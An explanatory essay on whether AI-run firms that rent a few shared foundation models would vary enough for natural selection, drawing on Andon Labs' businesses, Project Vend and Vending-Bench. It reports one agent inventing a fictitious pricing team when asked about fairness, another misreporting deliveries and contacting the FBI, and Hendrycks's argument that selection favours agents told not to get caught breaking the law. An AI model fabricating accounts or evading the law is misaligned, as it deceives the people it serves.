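# Shared foundation models and heritable variation among AI-run firms

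## What natural selection among firms would require

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more descendants than others and those descendants resemble them. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes or bodies, and economists have long applied it to companies, which compete, fail and imitate one another. An AI-run firm is a new kind of business in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as email, a browser or a bank account) make the day-to-day decisions, while people are at most owners, overseers or hired workers. If such firms multiply, competition among them might shape their traits much as it shapes those of a species.

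Natural selection among firms requires heritable variation, meaning differences among firms that their successors tend to share. It is an open question whether AI-run firms would have enough of it, because many of them might use the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many products and firms. The companies that train these models and supply them to firms are called providers. Anthropic, for instance, provides the Claude models, and Google provides Gemini. Training such a model costs so much that there are few providers, so a thousand AI-run firms might share a handful of models, and a provider that altered its model would alter every firm using it.

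### AI-run firms in 2026

The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money to manage. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, took a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason and a cheaper Google model to speak, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which cites NBC News. Luna hired two shop workers. In August 2026 it dismissed one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that the agent had lost track of a policy it had written. By mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below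 the cost of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Those figures come from an SFGate reporter's account of a visit, excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

People still do a great deal there. They signed the lease, and Andon Labs' operations team approves significant purchases, Moneywise reports. The clerks do the physical work and are formally employed by Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports Petersson's description of these businesses as having no human decision-makers. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. SFGate's reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. The shop fits the definition of an AI-run firm if people approve only the large purchases, but hardly fits it if they must approve every decision.

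Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm on the same plan but with a different model, Gemini. Its agent, Mona, arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas make and serve the coffee. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported that the café took just over $5,700 in the first weeks after its mid-April opening and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, much of it spent on one-off set-up costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the token bill equals or exceeds the takings. Andon Labs conceded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its earlier agents had made a meaningful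 profit, even with regular intervention by staff.

Polsia, an online platform, builds and operates internet businesses for customers, who pay $50 a month and give up 20% of revenue. In Mixergy's interview *This AI generates $689K*, founder Ben Cera claims that Polsia has no employees and reached annualised revenue of almost $800,000 within two months of launch. That revenue is the platform's own, so it gives little indication of whether the businesses on it prosper. Andon Labs has since moved in a similar direction, announcing in September 2026 that it would open Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list.

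AI-run firms exist, at least in a heavily supervised form, but there is no sign yet of a population of them under selection. The shop and the café stay open because their owner learns from them, and the founders have written that they do not want to build a chain of AI-run stores. Natural selection does not yet act on these businesses, because they can lose money for months without closing and would not open branches if they made money. The argument is therefore about what would happen if AI-run firms became common and had to survive on their earnings.

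### Lewontin's conditions and what Godfrey-Smith added

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must differ in their traits, their reproductive success must vary with those traits, and the traits must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. It is usually obvious what counts as an organism's offspring. For a firm, the nearest equivalent is a successor firm, which someone (possibly an AI agent) sets up by copying an existing firm or splitting off from it.

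Heredity is the condition people most easily take for granted. Imagine a field of genetically identical plants, half in rich soil and half in poor. Those in rich soil grow to 60 centimetres and set 30 seeds each, while those in poor soil grow to 40 centimetres and set 10. The average height is 50 centimetres, but it rises to 55 if each plant is counted once for every seed it sets, because the taller plants reproduce more. The difference in height came from the soil, which seeds do not inherit, so when the wind scatters the seeds evenly over both soils, the next generation averages 50 centimetres again.

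If the 5-centimetre gap between the average parent and the population average came from genes that pass on in full, the next generation would average 55 centimetres. If half of the gap passed on, the average would be 52.5. The fraction that passes on is the heritability of the trait. For firms, it is the share of the differences among them that reappears, on average, in their successors. In its simplest form, the rule used by animal and plant breeders is that the change in one generation equals the heritability multiplied by that gap. If the heritability is zero, the next generation will be no taller, however large the gap is.

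A successful business can be copied more often than others without changing how businesses are run. Suppose two AI-run cafés start with the same model and the same instructions, but one happens to be beside a railway station. It thrives, and its owner copies its software into ten new cafés wherever there is a vacant lease. On average, these will do no better than ten copies of the other café would have done, because they inherit the same software but not the location.

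Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a population can meet them but barely evolve. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used a set of properties that come in degrees to distinguish these marginal cases from clear ones, in which selection can build complex adaptations over many generations. Two of the properties, the fidelity of heredity and the abundance of variation, refine Lewontin's conditions. Another is competition, meaning whether one member's success comes at the expense of the rest, as with two cafés on a street that can support only one.

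His remaining two properties are continuity and the extent to which success depends on a member's own character. Continuity means that small changes in a member make small changes in its success. If rewording one line of an agent's instructions could bankrupt a sound business, improvements would not accumulate, because each slight departure from a good design would have unpredictable results. The café by the station scores low on the second property, as does a firm that outlives its rivals because its provider happened to cut prices.

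Godfrey-Smith also showed that a population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still not change. An influence that pushes every offspring in the same direction, away from its parent, can cancel the effect of selection. Such influences are unusual in most of biology, but they could be routine among firms that rent their AI models from a provider.

### The case that AI-run firms would meet the conditions

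Human companies vary, and markets eliminate some of them, but companies do not reliably pass on their traits. The essayist Gwern Branwen has asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves until every business descends from one hyper-efficient ancestor. He answers that corporations cannot replicate because they consist of people, who cannot be copied, and that a corporation may struggle even to reproduce itself from one decade to the next as staff leave and its culture becomes rigid.

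In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Gwern and argues that a firm whose workers and managers are all AIs would not face the same obstacle. Its owner could copy a gifted engineer, a whole team whose skills fit together, or whatever combination had worked best, with the tacit knowledge intact. Someone could make a hundred copies of an AI equivalent of Elon Musk and give each one an industry and $100 million, which is impossible with a person. Patel expects such firms to undergo selection at unprecedented speed, with profit and loss as the external test of which ones work.

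He is writing about a future in which AI can do basically anything a human can, and he is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes it. Copying a firm's instructions, code and stored records doesn't require such advanced AI, since they are already files. But much of a present-day firm is not a file. Someone who copied everything on Luna's servers would not have the lease, the clerk or the clerk's judgment.

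Parts of the essay also count against selection among firms. Patel imagines a central AI that continually sends out copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. The company becomes the product of a single mind, which makes it efficient and uniform. He also wonders why other firms would exist if the first to automate everything could replicate any supplier in-house. He does not regard this as inevitable, but a single giant firm would leave no population to select from. However, he expects that once labour is trivial to copy, a firm's advantage will lie in its own data and industry knowledge. Firms would then differ in ways that a successor could inherit.

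Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI systems in general, under the slightly different names of variation, retention and differential fitness. He argues that companies will produce wide variation by adapting their agents to different tasks and giving them different goals and constraints. Developers will copy the designs that do well, and AIs may one day copy and edit their own code. The agents that spread will be those that best serve their users' competitive interests, including some whose users have replaced "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The number of generations matters more than the years they take, and AI generations could be very short. Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish agents. His units of selection are agents and designs, however, so extending his conclusion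 to firms requires a further argument.

### Where shared models create a difficulty

Hendrycks describes a scenario he considers far too optimistic. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI, sells it to everyone at a reasonable price and dominates the market, so its researchers' intentions shape most of the world's AI agents. He calls the scenario as a whole highly improbable, and it does require a great deal of luck, including trustworthy researchers. But a milder version of one part, in which a few providers supply most firms, requires no luck.

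In that milder version, faithful copying secures heredity but does not supply variation. If every firm were an exact copy of the next, half of them could go bankrupt and the survivors would be no different from the firms that failed. Heritability would be undefined, because it is a share of the differences among firms and there would be no differences. The ease of replication that sets AI-run firms apart from human ones could therefore leave selection with no differences to act on if every firm copies the same thing.

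Real firms will not be exact copies, and near-copies can still evolve. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA, yet selection has acted on human populations. Selection requires that the remaining differences affect success and that successors repeat them. Hendrycks's two instructions about the law make a good test. A firm can write either one, and a successor can inherit it word for word. But if the provider has trained the model so thoroughly that it behaves the same under both, firms with different instructions will act identically. If the model follows the wording closely, a difference of one line is both heritable and consequential.

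Some differences among AI-run firms may belong to their model suppliers rather than to the firms themselves. The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm have the same owner and much the same purpose, and one of the plainest contrasts between them is that Luna reasons with Claude and Mona with Gemini. If Claude-based shops drove out Gemini-based ones, competition among the firms would have spread Anthropic's product. A shop also does not need to inherit its model from a parent firm. Petersson says in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that Andon Labs will change Luna's models as new ones come out and always try to use the best. The shop could become far more capable this way without any competitor closing or successor opening. An observer who saw only the rising average performance of AI-run shops might well mistake it for the result of selection among them.

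Anyone assessing whether natural selection is acting on firms should therefore start by listing what a successor firm would receive from its parent, and which of those items the firm controls and which the provider controls. The next step is to measure how much behaviour differs among firms on the same model and among firms on different models, and how much of each difference is due to chance. If a difference is real, the assessor should check whether successors reproduce it, and then exclude the effects of providers' changes to their models, since these can look exactly like the results of selection. The last questions are whether selection is acting on the firms or on the providers behind them, and whether "breeding" would be a better word if people or platforms choose what to copy. This order saves work because, if firms on the same model differ only by chance, selection among them has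 no heritable differences to act on.

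## Listing what a firm controls and what its provider controls

An inventory of an AI-run firm should include everything that affects its decisions. The provider supplies the foundation model, which consists of weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output. After first training the model on huge amounts of text, the provider trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as being helpful to users, and may add safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. The firm-specific layer is everything else that shapes the firm's behaviour and that the firm itself controls. It includes the agent's written instructions, the scaffold (the code and tools that turn a model into an agent), the notes the agent keeps as a memory, the firm's business data and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

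For each item, the assessor should record who can change it, whether a successor firm can copy it, and whether it survives a change of model. The table lists the usual answers for a firm that rents a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps private.

| Layer | Who can change it | Can a successor copy it? | Does it survive a change of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider | No, but it can rent the same model | No |
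| Provider's later training and safeguards | The provider | No, but they come with the rented model | No |
| Fine-tuning | The firm, within the provider's limits | Only with the provider's permission | No, but the firm can reuse its training examples |
| Instructions | The firm | Yes | Yes, but the new model may respond differently |
| Scaffold | The firm, or a platform that supplies it | Yes, if the firm has the rights to the code | Mostly, with adjustments |
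| Memory | The firm and its agents | Yes | Yes, but the new model may use the notes differently |
| Business data | The firm | Yes, unless contracts or privacy law forbid it | Yes |

A good test of control is whether anyone else could change the item overnight without the firm's consent. Sometimes a company other than the model's provider can do this. For example, a change to Polsia's platform could alter the scaffold of every business on it at once. The inventory should list such a platform alongside the provider.

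The list should have a separate entry for the choice of model. Anthropic controls how Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves, but Andon Labs chose it for its San Francisco shop. That choice may be a single setting in the firm's code, which a successor would copy along with everything else.

The last column is harder to fill in than it looks. Instructions survive a change of model as text, but a paragraph written to correct one model's bad habit may be useless or even harmful with another. The assessor can check whether a file survives by looking for it, but has to run the new model with it to find out whether it still has the same effect.

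### Project Vend from phase one to phase two

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which nobody had fine-tuned for shopkeeping. The firm-specific layer consisted of instructions, web search, a tool for asking people to restock the shelves, a Slack channel for talking to customers, control over the checkout prices, and notes. Claudius needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

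Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It thought stronger instructions could restrain this willingness. A firm can therefore partly correct some traits that originate in the provider's layers by changing its own.

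Almost every layer changed in the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and later to 4.5. The operators rewrote the instructions so that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. They gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, a constant view of what each item in stock had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a "CEO" to set targets and approve financial decisions, and a third, Clothius, to design and sell merchandise. The business also gained a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

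The experiment cannot show whether the better models caused the improvement. The changes overlapped, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. If the model, the instructions, the tools, the extra agents and the new locations count as five changes that the operators could each have made or left out, there were 32 possible versions of the business. Project Vend tried only one sequence of them. The new tools might have improved the business even with the old model, or the new model might have run it well with the old tools. It is also possible that neither would have helped much alone, because the old model could not have used the new tools well.

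Anthropic believes that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. That is plausible, since quoting prices without research had been one of the shop's most expensive habits, but the belief rests on observation of the shop, not a controlled comparison. Before-and-after figures can also mislead. After the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money despite its CEO. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it did not provide an independent judgement.

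Some of the improvement may have come from the customers rather than from any of the layers. They were Anthropic's own staff, and they had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped the old Claudius too.

Separating the effects of the layers would have required several shops running at the same time with similar customers, including one with the old model and the new tools and another with the new model and the old tools. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the set-ups from both phases, but comparing two complete set-ups doesn't show which layer caused a difference. A copy of the shop would inherit an advantage over its rivals if the improvement came from the instructions and tools, but not if it came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which any rival could rent.

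### Counting independent providers

After making an inventory for each firm, the assessor works out how many independent providers the whole population relies on. A simple count can mislead because it gives a provider with 1% of the market the same weight as one with 60%. The effective number of providers corrects for this. It is 1/Σs², where s is each provider's market share and Σ is the sum over all providers.

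Suppose three providers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of firms. The chance that two firms picked at random use the same provider is the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives the effective number of providers, about 2.6, which means the population is as concentrated as if 2.6 equally large providers supplied it. If the shares were 90%, 5% and 5%, the effective number would be only 1.2.

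Economists usually report the same quantity as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number. When only the largest share, s, is known, the effective number lies between 1/s and 1/s². For example, a market whose leader has 50% has an effective number between 2 and 4, however many small competitors there are.

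The best academic data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers usage until December 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. By that month, 85 companies and groups had models available there, but the largest had between 25% and 50% of usage over the year, and the second largest between 15% and 30%.

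Individual uses were more concentrated than the market as a whole. The index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many categories, including programming, health and marketing, equivalent to an effective number between 2 and about 3.3. For translation it approached 8,000, an effective number of about 1.25. The overall figure was lower because different providers led in different categories. Since a translation agency competes with other translation agencies, the figure for a firm's own line of business is usually the relevant one for selection.

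These shares measure tokens, so one heavy user can outweigh thousands of small ones, whereas a study of selection should count each firm once. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the shares as representative of the global market.

A survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures provides a rough check. Its estimates of companies' spending on access to models, cited in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), give Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The effective number is about 3.5, however the remaining 4% is divided. An investor's survey is weaker evidence than usage records, but both sources suggest a number nearer to 3 than to 85.

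The number can also change quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, recall that in September 2023 OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might concentrate again, because developing a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little.

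The most common mistake in this count is to treat brands that resell the same model as separate providers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and Anthropic also sells access directly. Four firms that each buy Claude from a different one of these sellers all have the same model provider. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models by December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. A model can also appear under an unfamiliar name. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, appeared on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha". Many AI products are "wrappers", which put an interface and some specialised tools around another company's model. The assessor should trace every brand back to the company that trained its model.

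Even a correct count of providers gives only an upper limit on independence, since models from different providers may behave alike. Andon Labs used six models across its seven vending machines and found that all the agents tried too hard to please customers.

### Using several models and switching between them

Some firms use more than one provider, as Luna's shop does for reasoning and speech. The inventory should therefore list the model used for each role and its approximate share of the work. Fradkin (2025, *Demand for LLMs*) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, although a marketplace designed to make switching easy will tend to attract developers who want to switch.

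Records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose customers probably include more established companies, suggest that most firms still depend on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms gave more than 90% of their usage to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. A firm that splits its usage 90 to 10 between two providers has an effective number of 1.2 providers. The Azure figures count models rather than providers, and the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so many firms with two models would still have had one provider.

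Customers often upgrade to a newer model from the same provider, and for those who do, the provider is a more durable trait than the model. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Much the same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, although many customers kept using 3.7.

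Providers' shares changed a lot over the same year. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's rose to just above 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a substantial share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. But shares can change without any firm switching provider. For example, the launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new usage rather than taken it from other models. The OpenRouter data are mostly totals, so they can't be used to measure how often a typical firm leaves its provider. An assessor with access to firms' own records should record the date of every model change and whether the provider changed too.

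Models do not stay popular for long. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. A firm can delay a change by version pinning, which means staying on a fixed, dated version of a model, but only until the provider withdraws that version. Without pinning, a successor set up a year after its parent would probably start with a different model than its parent did, even if it copied every file.

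### Open weights and fine-tuning

A firm can control the weights by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to download. If the firm runs the model on its own computers, the developer cannot alter that copy. The firm can keep it unchanged or fine-tune it, and can give the result to a successor as a file. The successor can then inherit the weights and the developer's later training, which a renting firm cannot copy. The licence may still impose limits. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, excludes companies with 700 million or more monthly users, though this is unlikely to affect a small firm such as a café.

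A firm has less control when it rents an open-weight model from a hosting company. Demirer and colleagues note that hosts can serve slightly different versions of the same model, for instance by shortening the context window or using less precise arithmetic. The firm can still take the same weights to another host or run them itself.

Fine-tuning a closed model leaves the firm much more exposed. Windsurf, which makes a coding agent, had fine-tuned one of Anthropic's models and offered it to users by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Ramzanali and Rajan write, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end its direct access to Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan are campaigning for a law against this kind of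 refusal, but the case shows Windsurf's dependence on Anthropic whether or not the decision was fair. Windsurf had chosen the training examples, but it and any successor could use the resulting model only while Anthropic agreed to supply it.

Closed models still account for most usage on OpenRouter, even though open weights give firms much more control and Demirer and colleagues found open models to be 87% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Open models' share of usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Benchmarks may not measure some of what closed models do better, or customers may have doubts about privacy and support.

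Closed models have also tended to be more capable. Korinek and Vipra report scores from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model was 73 points ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1, which by the leaderboard's formula means people would have preferred OpenAI's answer about 60% of the time. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan cited evidence that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed.

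When listing what a firm controls, the gap between models on the firm's own tasks matters more than the gap between the two best models in the world. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of usage, customers chose models well below the highest score available. A translation business might lose little by running its own open model, while a programming business might lose customers. Andon Labs has used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for one of its vending agents. When a member of Andon Labs' staff asked who made sure its prices were fair, the agent invented a four-person pricing team and named its members. A firm that kept this model would not depend on provider updates, but it would have to deal with this kind of fabrication itself.

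Two firms that fine-tune the same open-weight model still share most of what the developer trained into it. A firm's inventory should therefore record both the original model and the firm's changes to it.

Public templates create the same problem for instructions and scaffolds. Suppose thirty shops download a free set of instructions and code for a shopkeeping agent, and each changes only the shop's name. The template does not distinguish these shops from one another, and an unrelated newcomer could download it tomorrow. The assessor should therefore compare each shop's files with the template and count only the differences as the shop's own, even though each shop can edit its whole copy and pass it on to a successor. If the shops install the template's updates automatically, the inventory should also list the template's maintainer, because one edit by the maintainer would change all thirty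 shops.

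## Measuring how much firms differ within and between models

The assessor has to measure what firms do, because an inventory lists only what could make them differ. Firms with identical files may still make different decisions, and a difference in files may not change decisions at all. The measurement requires a numerical trait that could affect a firm's survival, such as its mark-up over cost or the share of refund requests it grants. Profit alone is a poor choice because it reflects a firm's luck and location as well as its conduct. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that run vending machines, similarly argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

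### Splitting the variance into three parts

Variance, the average squared distance from a group's mean, is the usual measure of how much the group's members differ. It suits this task because the contributions of independent sources add up. A firm's measured trait is the sum of the average across all firms and the effects of its model, its firm-specific layer, and chance. The average is the same for every firm, so the variance has three parts, one for each effect.

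Variation between models comes from differences in the average behaviour of firms on different models. When each provider supplies only one model, this is also the variation between providers. Stable firm differences are gaps between firms on the same model that would reappear if every firm started again from the same point. Run-to-run variation consists of chance gaps that would be different next time.

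In an invented example, the trait is the percentage of profit that each of six AI-run firms keeps in reserve. Three firms use model A and keep 38%, 40% and 42%. The other three use model B, from a different provider, and keep 58%, 60% and 62%. The overall average is 50%, and the firms' distances from it are 12, 10, 8, 8, 10 and 12 percentage points. The squares of these distances add up to 616, and dividing by six gives a variance of 102.67.

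The firms on model A average 40% and those on model B average 60%. Each model's average is 10 points from the overall average, so the variance between models is 10² = 100. Within each model, one firm is at the average and the other two are 2 points away, so the variance within models is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67.

Anyone with the firms' accounts could calculate this much, but the accounts cannot show how much of the 2.67 is due to chance. The firm that kept 42% may have more cautious instructions than the firm that kept 38%, or the two may have the same tendencies and different luck. To find out, the assessor has to restart each firm several times with the same model version, instructions, code, notes, data, opening balance and market. Any differences among reruns of one firm must be due to chance, because nothing else has changed. If the reruns show that chance accounts for 2.00 of the 2.67,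 stable differences between firms account for the remaining 0.67.

| Source of the differences (invented example) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 100.00 | 97.40% |
| Stable firm differences | 0.67 | 0.65% |
| Run-to-run variation | 2.00 | 1.95% |
| Total | 102.67 | 100% |

The chance part needs a correction because there are so few firms. The variance of three firms around their own average includes only two-thirds of the chance variance of a single firm. Reruns of one firm would therefore need a variance of about 3.00, a typical swing of 1.7 percentage points, for chance to account for 2.00 of the variance within models. Chance also shifts the two models' averages slightly, but this would add only about 0.5 to the variance of 100 between models.

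Rerunning a firm can reveal chance differences that watching a single run for longer would miss. Suppose an agent happens to keep 42% of profit in its first month and records the figure in its notes. It may then keep 42% every month because it consults the notes, which would make an accident look like a settled policy. If the same firm started again, it might settle on 39%. Whether a successor given the notes would also keep 42% is a separate question.

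Chance affects how a firm behaves, partly because a model generates each word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Customers and suppliers also behave unpredictably, and a small early difference can grow. Nobody can restart a real café with the same customers on the same days, so to measure the effect of chance, the assessor has to simulate the market, present the agent with recorded situations again, or launch several identical online businesses at once.

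The figure of 100 also needs checking, because it shows where the differences lie, not what caused them. If one consultancy had set up all three firms on model A and given them the same spending rule, that rule might explain the gap. Running each firm's files on the other model would show whether the rule or the model was the cause. If the model A firms began to keep about 60% when they ran on model B, the cause would be the model.

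### Run-to-run variation in Vending-Bench

Simulated businesses provide the best evidence on run-to-run variation because researchers can restart them as often as they like. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent researched products, ordered them from wholesalers by email, set prices, and directed a second agent that stood in for a human worker and restocked the machine. Another model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the business's net worth, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price.

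Each model completed five runs with identical instructions and tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, but its lowest run ended with $476. Only three of its five runs ended with more than the original $500, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. In its best run, the agent tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that weekends were busier. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily charges continued. Both runs had the same model and the same firm-specific layer, though an observer might take them for two firms with very different management.

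Every model had runs that went wrong in this way. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up, so lack of memory probably does not explain them. They expected people to be more consistent, which is plausible, but they tested only one person, who finished with $844 after five hours.

Those results are from February 2025, and agents have become much better at the task. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, scores agents by their final bank balance, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Single runs can still go badly wrong. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership" in one run.

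The leaderboard gives a margin for each average: plus or minus $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $373 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranked tenth. If these margins are standard deviations, a typical run falls within about 5% to 20% of its model's average. If they are standard errors, which measure uncertainty about the average, individual runs vary more than twice as much, because the standard error of an average over five runs is the standard deviation divided by √5.

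The variance split depends heavily on which interpretation is correct. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the averages have a variance of about 5.5 million squared dollars, and the squared margins average about 1.7 million. After subtracting the effect of chance on the averages, differences between models account for about three-quarters of the variance among runs if the margins are standard deviations, but only about a third if they are standard errors. Including all 63 models on the leaderboard would probably increase the share due to differences between models, because it would add much weaker ones. An assessor should ask for the result of every run, because the variance cannot be split using averages with ambiguous margins.

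The models' results also cover only a small part of the possible range. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's average. Differences that look large on the leaderboard may be small compared with the difference between competent and incompetent management of the same vending machine.

Vending-Bench cannot measure stable differences between firms, because every run has the same instructions and tools. An assessor could adapt it by writing ten sets of instructions for the same model and running each set five times. If the averages for the ten sets differed by more than would be expected from the variation among runs with the same instructions, the instructions would have produced stable differences. The same design would work with other simulated businesses, such as the online stores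 and supermarket listed in *AutoVend*.

### How much context changes a model's advice

A study of business advice gives some idea of how much firms run on the same model might differ. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and other large language models to advise companies on seven common strategic choices. Across very different companies, the models mostly recommended standing out from competitors rather than selling a standard product cheaply, using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and planning for the long term rather than the short term. Romasanta and colleagues call this preference for fashionable ideas "strategy trendslop".

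Detailed company descriptions reduced the biases only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, a University of Duisburg-Essen summary of the study. The newsletter AI Marketing Insights puts the shift in recommendations at about 11%, but the figure is second-hand and it is unclear what the percentage measures.

If AI-run firms took this advice, a discount grocer and a luxury hotel using the same model would both try to stand out and plan for the long term, whatever their business records showed. Firms would differ little in basic strategy, where variation might matter most. The strategy most firms shared could also be wrong for many of them, and competition would have few alternatives to favour.

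The trendslop study shows that context is a weak source of differences among firms, but gives little indication of how strong a source direct instructions would be. A description of a company gives the model facts and leaves the choice to it, whereas an owner can write an instruction that makes the choice, such as to charge less than every competitor within a mile. A model that recommends standing out when asked for advice may still follow such an instruction faithfully, as Claudius seems to have followed its new procedures in Project Vend.

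### Whether firms become different when difference pays

Competition often rewards firms for being unlike their rivals. Two cafés on one street may both do better if one specialises in breakfast and the other in cakes. If agents responded to such incentives, firms running on the same model might become different from one another without being told to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested this in a much simpler setting in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026).

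Researchers gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In another, participants had to match an unseen partner's answer, and in a third they had to give a different one. People could earn a dollar for succeeding, while the models' instructions only described a reward. Each model did each task 50 times in each version, with no memory of earlier answers. The researchers then calculated the agreement rate, the probability that two independent answers are the same.

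| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

With an incentive to differ, two runs of the same model agreed less than half as often as they did without the incentive, and two different models agreed only a quarter as often. But two runs of one model still agreed about seven times as often as two people did. Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek-R1's agreement rate fell to 11%, while Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 93% of the time despite the incentive. Models that reason in writing before answering were better at giving different answers.

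When any answer would do, two runs of the same model disagreed 42% of the time, and two different models disagreed 63% of the time. Rerunning a single model would therefore produce about two-thirds of the disagreement seen between models. Without the reruns, a researcher would have attributed all of it to differences between models.

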